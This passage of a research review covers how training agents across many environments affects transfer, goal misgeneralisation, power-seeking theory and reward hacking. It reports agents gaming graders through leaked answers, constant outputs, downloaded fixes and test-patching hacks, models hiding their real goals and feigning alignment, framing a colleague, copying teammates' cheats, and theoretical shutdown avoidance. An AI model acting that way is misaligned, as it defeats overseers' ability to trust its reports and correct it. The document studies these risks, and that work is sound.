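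So training in one environment, rather than thousands, can be enough to produce some transfer. Mehta attributes this to varied and difficult tasks, reliable grading and realistic work. Serving retail customers is close to what the model had practised, so the larger of the two gains is not evidence of distant transfer. There was also no comparison with training the same model in many simpler environments, so the result doesn't show that one good environment is better than many ordinary ones.

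Corecraft is also broad in one sense, because the tasks within its single environment vary. It would rank lowest by number of environments, but its goals may differ more from one another than the goals of tasks built on a hundred simple databases.

### Varying only the harness

A new environment usually comes with new tools, instructions and formats for results. An agent trained in many environments may therefore be better at handling an unfamiliar interface without having learned anything new about pursuing goals. Bai and colleagues tested this by keeping the tasks the same and varying the harness, the software layer between the model and its environment.

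They trained some models through one harness and others through the 18 combinations described earlier, with the same number of training steps. They then tested the models on three benchmarks through 18 new combinations and through Claude Code, an outside harness that none of the models had trained with. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% on average before training, 29.8% after training through one harness, and 39.0% after training through the 18 combinations. Varying the harness added 9.2 percentage points, more than the 7.9 points gained from training through one harness.

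The benefit was smaller in the other comparisons. With a different training algorithm, the same model scored 33.9% with one harness and 36.9% with 18. A 30-billion-parameter model gained about 5.5 points from the variety of harnesses with either algorithm.

When the smaller model used Claude Code for a set of professional tasks, training through only one harness lowered its score from 6.8% to 5.8%, while training through 18 harnesses raised it from 6.8% to 14.8%.

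These gains required no new goals, so tests that add environments are harder to interpret. Agent-World's 1,978 environments include almost 20,000 tools, and the outside benchmarks have their own tools. Some of the improvement between 10 and 500 environments could be due to the effect Bai and colleagues found.

### The effect of goals alone

Most of these studies change goals, tools and rules together. When an agent moves from a flight-booking database to a hospital's, it gets new requests, new functions and new consequences, and an improvement on held-out tests could come from any of them. Studies with more environments also tend to have more goals. Agent-World's reinforcement learning used about 5,000 tasks, or between two and three per environment, a similar ratio to DeepSeek-V3.2's general tasks.

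Xi and colleagues tested whether training on easy goals helps an agent achieve harder ones in the same environment. They split each environment's tasks into an easy half and a hard half, according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training that model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4%, only 3.9 points higher. By contrast, training on all the WebShop tasks produced an average gain of only 4.8 points in the other four environments. Much of what the agent learned seems to have been about how the shop works, which helped it achieve other goals there.

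Gains were smaller on SearchQA, where knowing how to use a search engine helps less because the difficulty lies in the question. Training on its easy questions raised success on the hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%, and training on the hard questions themselves raised it to only 27.0%.

Even this comparison varied the difficulty of goals, not their breadth. In every WebShop task, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. A direct test would keep the databases, tools, harness and total practice fixed and change only the number of different requests. A developer could take 50 environments and their tasks from Agent-World's pipeline, then train one agent on two tasks in each environment, repeated many times, and another on 200 tasks in each, repeated less often. Testing both agents on new requests in those 50 environments, and then in 50 others, would show how much increasing the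 number of goals helps by itself.

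## Which goals a broadly trained agent pursues outside training

Tests of transfer usually measure whether an agent can still do something useful in an unfamiliar situation. But an agent can also keep all its skills there and use them to pursue the wrong goal. If the cups in training were always on the kitchen table, a robot sent to fetch a cup from the garden might skilfully navigate to the table instead. This competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations unlike those of training is called goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even if every reward in training was correct, which distinguishes it from reward hacking, where the agent exploits a fault in the grader.

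### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

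CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so these agents trained on many different layouts and learned to handle new obstacles. But in every level, the route to the coin was also the route to the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more often still when the share was larger. Including some levels that separated reaching the coin from reaching the end mattered more than the number of different levels.

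A little variation in training does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

They also argue that goal misgeneralisation requires varied training. An agent that has seen only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, and it gets stuck on a new level. Broad training gives an agent the skills to pursue a goal in new places, and those skills work just as well for a wrong goal.

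An agent that pursues the wrong goal may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each situation. The value estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made it permeable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

### Training on the levels that reveal a wrong goal

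If a few informative levels can correct an agent's goal, a developer could try to find them and train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this idea in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and the mouse earns 1 for reaching it. A mouse that always heads for the corner averages about 0.99, while one that always reaches the cheese averages 1. Training rarely achieves the best possible average, and if it stops within 0.02 of it, it could produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

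One proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible result) is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 1 whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so an ideal adversary would give it only such mazes until it learned to look for the cheese. If the agent can see the whole level, and training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent is within 0.02 of optimal on every mix of levels.

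Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of informative levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the three environments and about 1% in the third. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results suggest there is no standard share developers could rely on. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%.

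When the researchers computed regret exactly, the most flexible method, which also edits levels to make similar ones, avoided the problem at every non-zero share tested. But in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the method did worse than ordinary training when they used a common estimate of regret based on the agent's best result so far on each level. High scores were so rare on the informative levels that this estimate understated how much better the agent could have done.

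The adversary can't select levels that distinguish the goals if there are none in training, unless it can create them by editing. The method also requires correct rewards in these unusual situations, where a developer may not have thought carefully about what to reward.

Worst-case training also has a drawback. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that learning can stall once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible. For example, if a maze has a fork where the mouse can only guess, its regret there can't fall to zero. The adversary may then keep choosing that maze, even though the mouse could still improve in others. They propose a refined method that lets the agent keep learning.

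### What varied goals can rule out

Moving the coin changes the situation but keeps the goal the same, and a developer could also vary the goal. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a red cross, and the developer wants it to go to crosses of any colour. The table lists three rules the agent might learn and whether each would earn the full reward in three kinds of training level.

| Rule | Red cross alone | Blue cross alone | Red cross beside an unrewarded red diamond |
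|---|---|---|---|
| Go to red things | yes | no | no |
| Go to crosses | yes | yes | yes |
| Go to any object | yes | yes | no |

If an agent is rewarded only for red crosses, it could learn to pursue red things, crosses or any object. Adding blue crosses as a goal rules out the "red things" rule, but "any object" still fits. To rule out "any object" too, the agent needs a level containing something it should leave alone. Extra goals show the agent more things that earn a reward, but they don't necessarily show it things that don't.

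*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

When several rules fit an agent's training, logic alone isn't enough to predict which one it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In the next experiment, the tendency was the opposite.

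### Two goals in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned one goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned one goal and then a second. Each training maze contained only the goal object.

They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 276 pairings included colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and each agent attempted every pairing 100 times. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic.

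The agents' choices were fairly consistent. If an agent usually chose A over B and B over C, it also tended to choose A over C. Brown and Young could therefore summarise each agent's preferences by giving every object a score. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were left out, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time, averaged over these agents and 190 others, most of which had trained with decoys.

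Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The contrast with the yellow gem suggests that the outcome depends on which colours and shapes compete, and perhaps on details of the network and its training.

Agents also kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. For example, when an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red was mainly what grew, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had started with the red cross.

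Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the most recent goal was much worse, with an error of 0.204. A version without the order of the goals was almost as good as the full model, with an error of 0.153. The goals an agent has practised therefore seem to matter much more than their order, except when the goals share a feature.

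The agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects. Most agents still ignored most objects, but this tendency weakened with longer and more varied training.

Here, a second goal mostly added to the things an agent pursued. This counts against the simple claim that breadth cures goal misgeneralisation, with each new goal eliminating wrong rules until only the intended one is left. The table above suggests a reason. With one object in each maze, "go to any object" always earns the full reward, so new goals can make agents more likely to learn that rule, and nothing in training discourages it.

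However, the agents learned their goals one after another, and mixed training might give a different result. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and some of the more varied training also lasted longer. Most importantly, nobody told the agents which object to fetch, so they could not learn that the right object depends on a request.

### Following the goal one is given

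The case for broad training looks stronger when the agent receives its goal as an input. When a robot trains on many equally common instructions that call for different results, no fixed goal earns much reward, so training strongly favours a policy that uses the instruction. If this argument is right, a broadly trained agent learns to adopt whatever goal it is given rather than keep one of its own.

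The argument depends on how evenly the developer samples the goals, not only on how many there are. If the robot is told to get a cup in nearly every episode, it can ignore its instructions and still score well. Episodes with other instructions reveal the fault but may be too rare to correct it, like the mazes with cheese outside the corner.

Some of the agents described earlier, including those trained in XLand, followed goals they had never practised. So agents can follow goals they weren't trained on, at least when the new goals have the same form as the old ones.

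An agent's ability to follow instructions can also fail abruptly. An unfamiliar word in the instruction stopped Newt, an agent trained on 200 tasks, from pushing objects it could otherwise sometimes push. This shows that an agent can respond to a much narrower range of instructions than its skills would allow, but not that Newt had a hidden goal of its own.

A deeper problem is that "follow the instruction" is only one of the rules that fit such training. A robot might instead learn to do whatever gets a high mark from the grader, or whatever makes the person in the room look pleased. As long as carrying out the instruction also does both, even a million different instructions will not distinguish between these rules. The developer would need situations where the rules conflict, and a grader that judges those situations correctly.

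Training on many goals also does little to discourage habits that help with every instruction. A robot has to charge its battery whether it is cooking, cleaning or fetching cups, so a rule such as "charge whenever possible" could earn rewards on all of these tasks. The agent could then start to pursue charging for its own sake, even when it no longer needs the power.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar in the environment with keys and chests. They rewarded the agent only for opening chests, but chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent pursued keys for their own sake, going out of its way to collect ones it didn't need before opening the last chests.

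### Keeping options open

Some means are useful for many different goals. A robot must be switched on to fetch cups, water plants or paint walls, and money would help with all three. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with different final goals may have reason to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open.

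Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this idea precise. They define the POWER of a state as the average, over a distribution of goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from that state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from state s, γ determines how much it values later rewards, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The first factor puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

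Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or enter a hall from which it can go to the kitchen, the bedroom or the garden and stay there. We don't know its goal, so we give each of the four final states an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The robot receives a state's reward at every step it spends in that state.

If the robot switches itself off, it has one possible outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. From the hall, it can choose the best of three outcomes. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the highest reward averages 3/4, which is the hall's POWER. A state from which the robot can choose among n such outcomes has a POWER of n/(n + 1).

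Switching off is best only if the off state has the highest of the four rewards, which happens for one random goal in four. The other three quarters favour the hall. (This fraction and the POWER of the hall are different quantities that happen to be equal here.)

These numbers depend on the goal distribution. If every goal in the distribution rewarded only the off state, that state would have the greatest POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any goal and consider all the goals obtained by reassigning its rewards to different states. They prove that if one choice offers copies of all of another's options, plus more, it is the better choice under at least half of the reassigned goals for which the two differ in value. The proof also requires some conditions on how the states connect. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, the theory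 implies a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to prefer the hall, because the three rooms come later. If the rewards of the next states are random, each choice is equally likely to be the best for this agent. Staying in operation is useful for more purposes when goals extend further into the future, regardless of how many goals there are.

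### Why a known goal changes the choice

POWER averages over goals, but an agent with a known goal has to do well only at that one. A robot whose goal is to be off switches itself off. If its goal is to be in the kitchen, it enters the hall because the kitchen is on the other side, and locking the bedroom and the garden would not make that goal harder to reach.

A robot with a known goal may even do better by choosing less POWER. Suppose there are three equally likely errands, and the robot can wait upstairs or downstairs. These are the rewards it could earn from each place:

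| | Errand 1 | Errand 2 | Errand 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Downstairs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Downstairs has the higher average, so it offers more POWER. But in two cases out of three, a robot that already knows its errand should be upstairs. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which most goals are better pursued without seeking POWER.

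The timing of instructions seems to matter as well as their variety. If each training episode begins with a clear goal, adding more goals doesn't by itself reward an agent for keeping its options open. If the agent has to prepare before instructions arrive, or if they change partway through, it does better by preserving access to whatever it may need. For example, a robot that doesn't yet know its errand should wait downstairs if it can reach more of the house from there. Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect, since even a robot with one fixed goal may benefit from having a second route in case the first is blocked.

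### From optimal agents to trained ones

The first theorems assume optimal agents that see the whole state of the environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the idea to many less capable ways of making decisions. Its argument depends on whether changing the decision-maker's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of the possible goals lead it to keep its options open, the tendency to seek power appears even without optimal behaviour.

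Training doesn't select goals at random from all possible ones, though. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

Suppose the robot enters a building unlike any it has seen, where it can switch itself off or go to one of three new rooms and stay there. Some goals that fit its training make switching off the best choice here. If we take one of these goals and swap the reward for being off with the reward for being in the first room, we get a new goal that makes going to that room the best choice, and we can do the same with the other two rooms. The robot never visited any of these states in training, so all three new goals fit the training equally well. Every fitting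 goal that makes shutdown the best choice therefore has three counterparts that don't, and at least three quarters of the fitting goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown. If there are n places that the robot can stay in or keep returning to, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

This count of goals gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any of them. Krakovna and Kramar list this as a simplifying assumption, and they also assume that the agent learns a goal at all. The experiments above make equal likelihood doubtful, since the CoinRun agents consistently learned to run to the right and Brown and Young's agents learned to value some features much more easily than others. Such tendencies could make shutdown avoidance either more or less likely than the count implies.

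The argument also assumes that the robot can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. Broad training could weaken this assumption by leaving fewer situations completely new. If training included being off and rewarded the robot for switching off on request, one could no longer freely swap that reward for another. But shutdown would still be new to a robot trained on a million errands that never involved it.

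### From useful sub-goals to harmful behaviour

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that keeping options open falls far short of taking power over people. An agent may not pursue power even when it would serve one of its goals, because its other goals can weigh against doing so. For example, Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery but also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity, and the theorems give little support for the claim that it would.

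Thorstad also criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the agents' designers. Developers choose rewards with care, so a random goal is a poor guide to what an agent will learn. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still assume that the agent learns one of those goals at random.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what agents with random desires would do. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results support only a few common sub-goals (preserving options, preserving one's current desires and leaving less of the future to chance), and general power-seeking is not one of them.

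Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. Power is useful for most goals, but which of two options offers more of it often depends on what the agent wants. For example, a kitchen gives a robot more power to cook, while a workshop gives it more power to build. Neither is better for most goals, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict which the robot will choose. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

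*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that varied training would expose an agent with harmful goals. A highly capable agent with such goals might behave well whenever it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned in training would then reinforce the harmful goals that motivated its good behaviour. More training situations would not help if the agent recognised them all as training. Regret-based selection would have the same weakness, because it selects situations where the agent earns less reward than it could. The argument is about future systems, and the small agents in the maze experiments provide no evidence for this kind of deception.

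### Language models

Language models learn from text about almost every human activity, so they are a natural test of whether very broad training leads to sensible goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that misgeneralisation becomes less likely and less extreme as systems grow more capable and encounter more environments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests, because only the chests earned points.

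These answers show that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it. They are weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent, since a model can know the right answer and not act on it. Even in CoinRun, the agent's actions did not lead to the situations to which it assigned higher value.

Brown and Young cite two 2025 studies, by Lynch and colleagues and by Naik and colleagues, which found that language-model agents given harmless tasks might take risky or malicious actions to achieve their goals. Broad knowledge evidently doesn't prevent such actions. But the studies tested already-trained models and did not compare models trained on more goals with models trained on fewer, so they don't show whether breadth makes this behaviour more or less likely.

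## Faulty rewards across many environments

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward in training is correct, but often the rewards are wrong. Suppose a grader decides whether a robot has loaded the dishwasher by checking that it is full and the door is shut. The grader would also reward the robot for filling the dishwasher with cushions, which would be reward hacking. A developer who adds environments usually adds graders too, and each new grader can have its own faults.

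### The arithmetic of grader faults

If each environment's grader independently has a 1% chance of being exploitable, the chance that at least one of 100 environments has an exploitable grader is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A collection of 2,000 environments, about the size of Agent-World's, would contain about 20 faulty ones.

This calculation should count graders rather than environments. One program may check every task in an environment, but in software repair each task usually has its own tests. If that is true of the 24,667 coding tasks listed for DeepSeek-V3.2, a 1% fault rate would mean about 247 faulty graders, no matter how few environments the tasks share. Adding goals can therefore increase the work of grading even if the environments stay the same.

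The 1% figure is also optimistic. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write software repairs that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found such repairs for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. Sonnet 5.5's repairs behaved differently on a case that the task described in only 21.8% of tasks. Rajan also cites another team's audit, which found about 16% of terminal tasks hackable (323 of 1,968).

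Shared templates change the estimate because they make faults occur together. If 2,000 environments come from 20 templates, and each template has a 1% chance of a fault that affects all 100 of its environments, the expected number of faulty environments is still 20. But the chance of no faults is 82%, and the chance of at least 100 faulty environments is 18%. In that second case, the agent would meet the same fault in 5% or more of its training, giving it many chances to learn to exploit it. But a single repair to the template would fix all 100 environments.

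Automatic checks lower the fault rate, but a large collection needs very good ones. Checks that catch 80% of faults would leave about four in the 2,000 independent environments. They would have to catch about 99.7% to bring the chance of any fault remaining below 5%. Several checks can also miss the same fault, especially if the same language model writes the graders and reviews them.

### What the filters miss

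A filter like Agent-World's, which keeps only tasks that a testing agent can sometimes complete, also keeps tasks that the agent passes by cheating. It can therefore raise the share of faulty graders. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate tasks have exploitable graders, and the testing agent passes all 10 by cheating. If it also solves 30% of the other 990 honestly, the filter keeps 307 tasks, and the share with faulty graders rises from 1% to 3.3%. (A filter that also discards tasks the agent always passes would catch the most reliable exploits.)

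Curricula based on learning progress may have a similar weakness. When an agent discovers an exploit, its score in that environment rises quickly, and the curriculum may then give it more practice there.

Another common check is to run a reference solution and confirm that the grader accepts it. This can reveal a grader that rejects correct work, but not one that accepts wrong work. Finding the latter requires wrong answers that look right, and someone has to verify that they are wrong. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 any of the reference solution, 31% of its successful "exploits" were in fact the correct repair.

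Language models also make mistakes when they repair tests. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests written by models rejected the reference solution. After Rajan discarded those tests, a language-model judge was still wrong in 38% of the checkable cases where it said a test blocked an exploit. The judge reported seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

Careful human work is slow and doesn't remove every fault either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, which averages about 33 minutes for each task in the benchmark. At that pace, DeepSeek's coding tasks would take more than 13,000 hours. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found 23 still hackable.

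Developers have already trained agents on wrong work that graders accepted. Rajan examined 873 recorded attempts from an open coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong repairs. One of these repairs checked for the tests' random numbers and looked up the expected answers in a table. Such faults may not always do much harm, though. In a comparison on programming problems that Rajan cites, training with leaky tests changed held-out performance by only 0.20 points.

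A developer can also look for faults during training, when the agent has a strong incentive to find them. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe a model trained in 147 environments to work in groups of agents. They had audited the environments before training but still made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories during the run. Every one to three days, they searched tens of thousands of recorded attempts for signs of cheating, such as trying to read the grader's files, and reconstructed the highest-scoring work to see what it did.

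The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that the agents could see some form of the reference answer, for example in an error message. In a task to build a program that runs WebAssembly code, printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. A filter that selects tasks of medium difficulty wouldn't detect this problem. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that empty, constant and do-nothing answers score about zero.

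When one way of cheating was blocked, agents sometimes found another. In one set of software tasks, agents could find the official repair in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, agents downloaded the repair from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Other fixes were easier to apply widely. One change to shared software stopped 48 environments from grading repeat submissions.

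### Whether variety makes cheating less rewarding

Varied graders also discourage cheating, because a trick that works on one grader usually fails on the rest. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks honestly and knows a trick that always works in one environment and never works elsewhere. If it trains only in that environment, using the trick raises its score from 0.5 to 1. If its training is split equally among 100 environments, using the trick everywhere lowers its score to 0.01.

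But the agent may learn to use the trick only where it works. This selective policy averages 0.505, only slightly more than an honest policy. However, training often compares several attempts at the same task, and in the faulty environment the trick still beats honest work by as much as it would if there were no other environments. Training across many environments therefore discourages indiscriminate cheating more than selective cheating.

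Training in more environments creates more places for faults, but it also gives the agent less time to find each one. Suppose each environment's grader has a 1% chance of being faulty, and an agent working in a faulty environment finds the exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average. If the agent makes 100,000 attempts in a single environment, it will almost certainly find the exploit if there is one, so its chance of finding an exploit is about 1%. If it splits those attempts evenly across 100 environments, it has only about a 10% chance of finding any fault that exists, but about a 9% chance of finding at least one exploit overall.

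In both cases, a faulty grader scores 1% of attempts on average. A developer with one environment runs a small risk that all of training is corrupted, while a developer with many will probably have a small part of training corrupted.

Training across many environments may also change what the agent learns from faulty rewards. If the faults vary, each trick works only occasionally, but the habit of looking for faults is useful wherever there is one. This resembles the difference between memorising training tasks and learning a general method, so broad training on faulty graders could in principle produce an agent that cheats more generally. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them.

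No published experiment seems to have varied the number of training environments and measured how often the trained agent cheats. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 problems from one environment with training on 5,000 from each of four, and finds that using four environments gave better results on outside tests. Researchers could reuse this design, plant faults in the same fraction of graders in each condition, and count how often each model exploits them.

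### How a hack spreads

Several experiments have trained models to cheat in one setting and tested them in others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on two outside sets of programming problems. They cheated less on the harder set, perhaps because cheating was harder there. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a model to exploit graders of code. The model also became 22.5% more sycophantic (likely to abandon a correct answer when the user disagreed), although sycophancy had earned it no reward. A detector trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others, so variety may help defences against cheating as well.

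An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), reports that a model trained to win approval for its advice then lied about bookings in a different environment. The paper found this transfer only in some cases.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested four kinds of loophole. Models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to change a score field they had access to, or to exaggerate how good their answers were. These exploits transferred to other settings in "structured but limited ways".

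The same paper found that a capable model can pass exploits on to other models that learn from its answers. When developers train separate specialist models and then combine them, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5, one faulty specialist could therefore affect the final model. In several cases, though, the exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them by reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them.

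Agents can also pick up cheats from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When they moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A fault in one environment could therefore affect work in others if the agents share records, even without further training.

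### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

A more serious possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. The best-known evidence that reward hacking can cause it comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products.

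*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes environments that allowed three hacks. A model could end the program with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a file that changed how the testing software behaved. Some models learned about the hacks from instructions in the prompt. Others learned about them before reinforcement learning, from synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts.

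The models learned to cheat, and they also behaved worse on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When asked about its goals, one model reasoned privately that it should not reveal the real one, though nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive.

According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied (covered in the next section), and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that the model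 then learns to cheat without learning that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Anthropic says it already uses this method in training Claude.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, all open models. They used programming-contest problems with the same three hacks. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, even though the prompt also told them not to. When only synthetic documents described the hacks, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

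Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. The average misalignment rate across the tests was between 4.0% and 6.4% in the worst runs with prompts, and reached 12.8% with documents. Much of the 12.8% came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found.

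Inoculation prompting also gave less clear results. Golechha and colleagues tried it on one small model, and misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts. In a related experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Another team in 2026 found frequent cheating with almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a varied set of coding environments, many of which needed different hacks. Nobody told the models about the hacks beforehand. Both models learned to cheat and did so more often in some new environments, but they scored about zero on the same six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The set-ups differed in several ways at once:

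| Models | Coding environments | How the models learned about the hacks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Used in its own production training | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Contest problems with three hacks | Documents or prompts | Some, but inconsistent |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Varied, with many kinds of hack | Trial and error | Almost none |

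The variety of hacks may explain the last result. A model that uses the same few hacks everywhere may come to treat cheating as part of its character, but if each environment needs a different hack, the model may only learn a set of techniques. The Kimi and GPT-OSS models seemed to have learned techniques more than a general drive to seek reward, since they often tried one familiar exploit in a new environment and then gave up.

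The comparison can't establish that breadth helped, because Anthropic's production environments may have been at least as varied. The models also had different earlier training, and the documents and prompts may have taught some of them to connect cheating with bad character. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B are both capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when they learned by imitating bad examples. Measurement could also explain part of the difference, because Golechha and colleagues adopted a stricter judge after finding that the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment.

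The design of the environment can reverse the effect of model size. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes training 11 models in three environments. Larger models behaved less harmfully in some environments and more harmfully in others, depending on details such as the role the prompt gave the model and how obvious the loophole was.

### Cheating rates across current models

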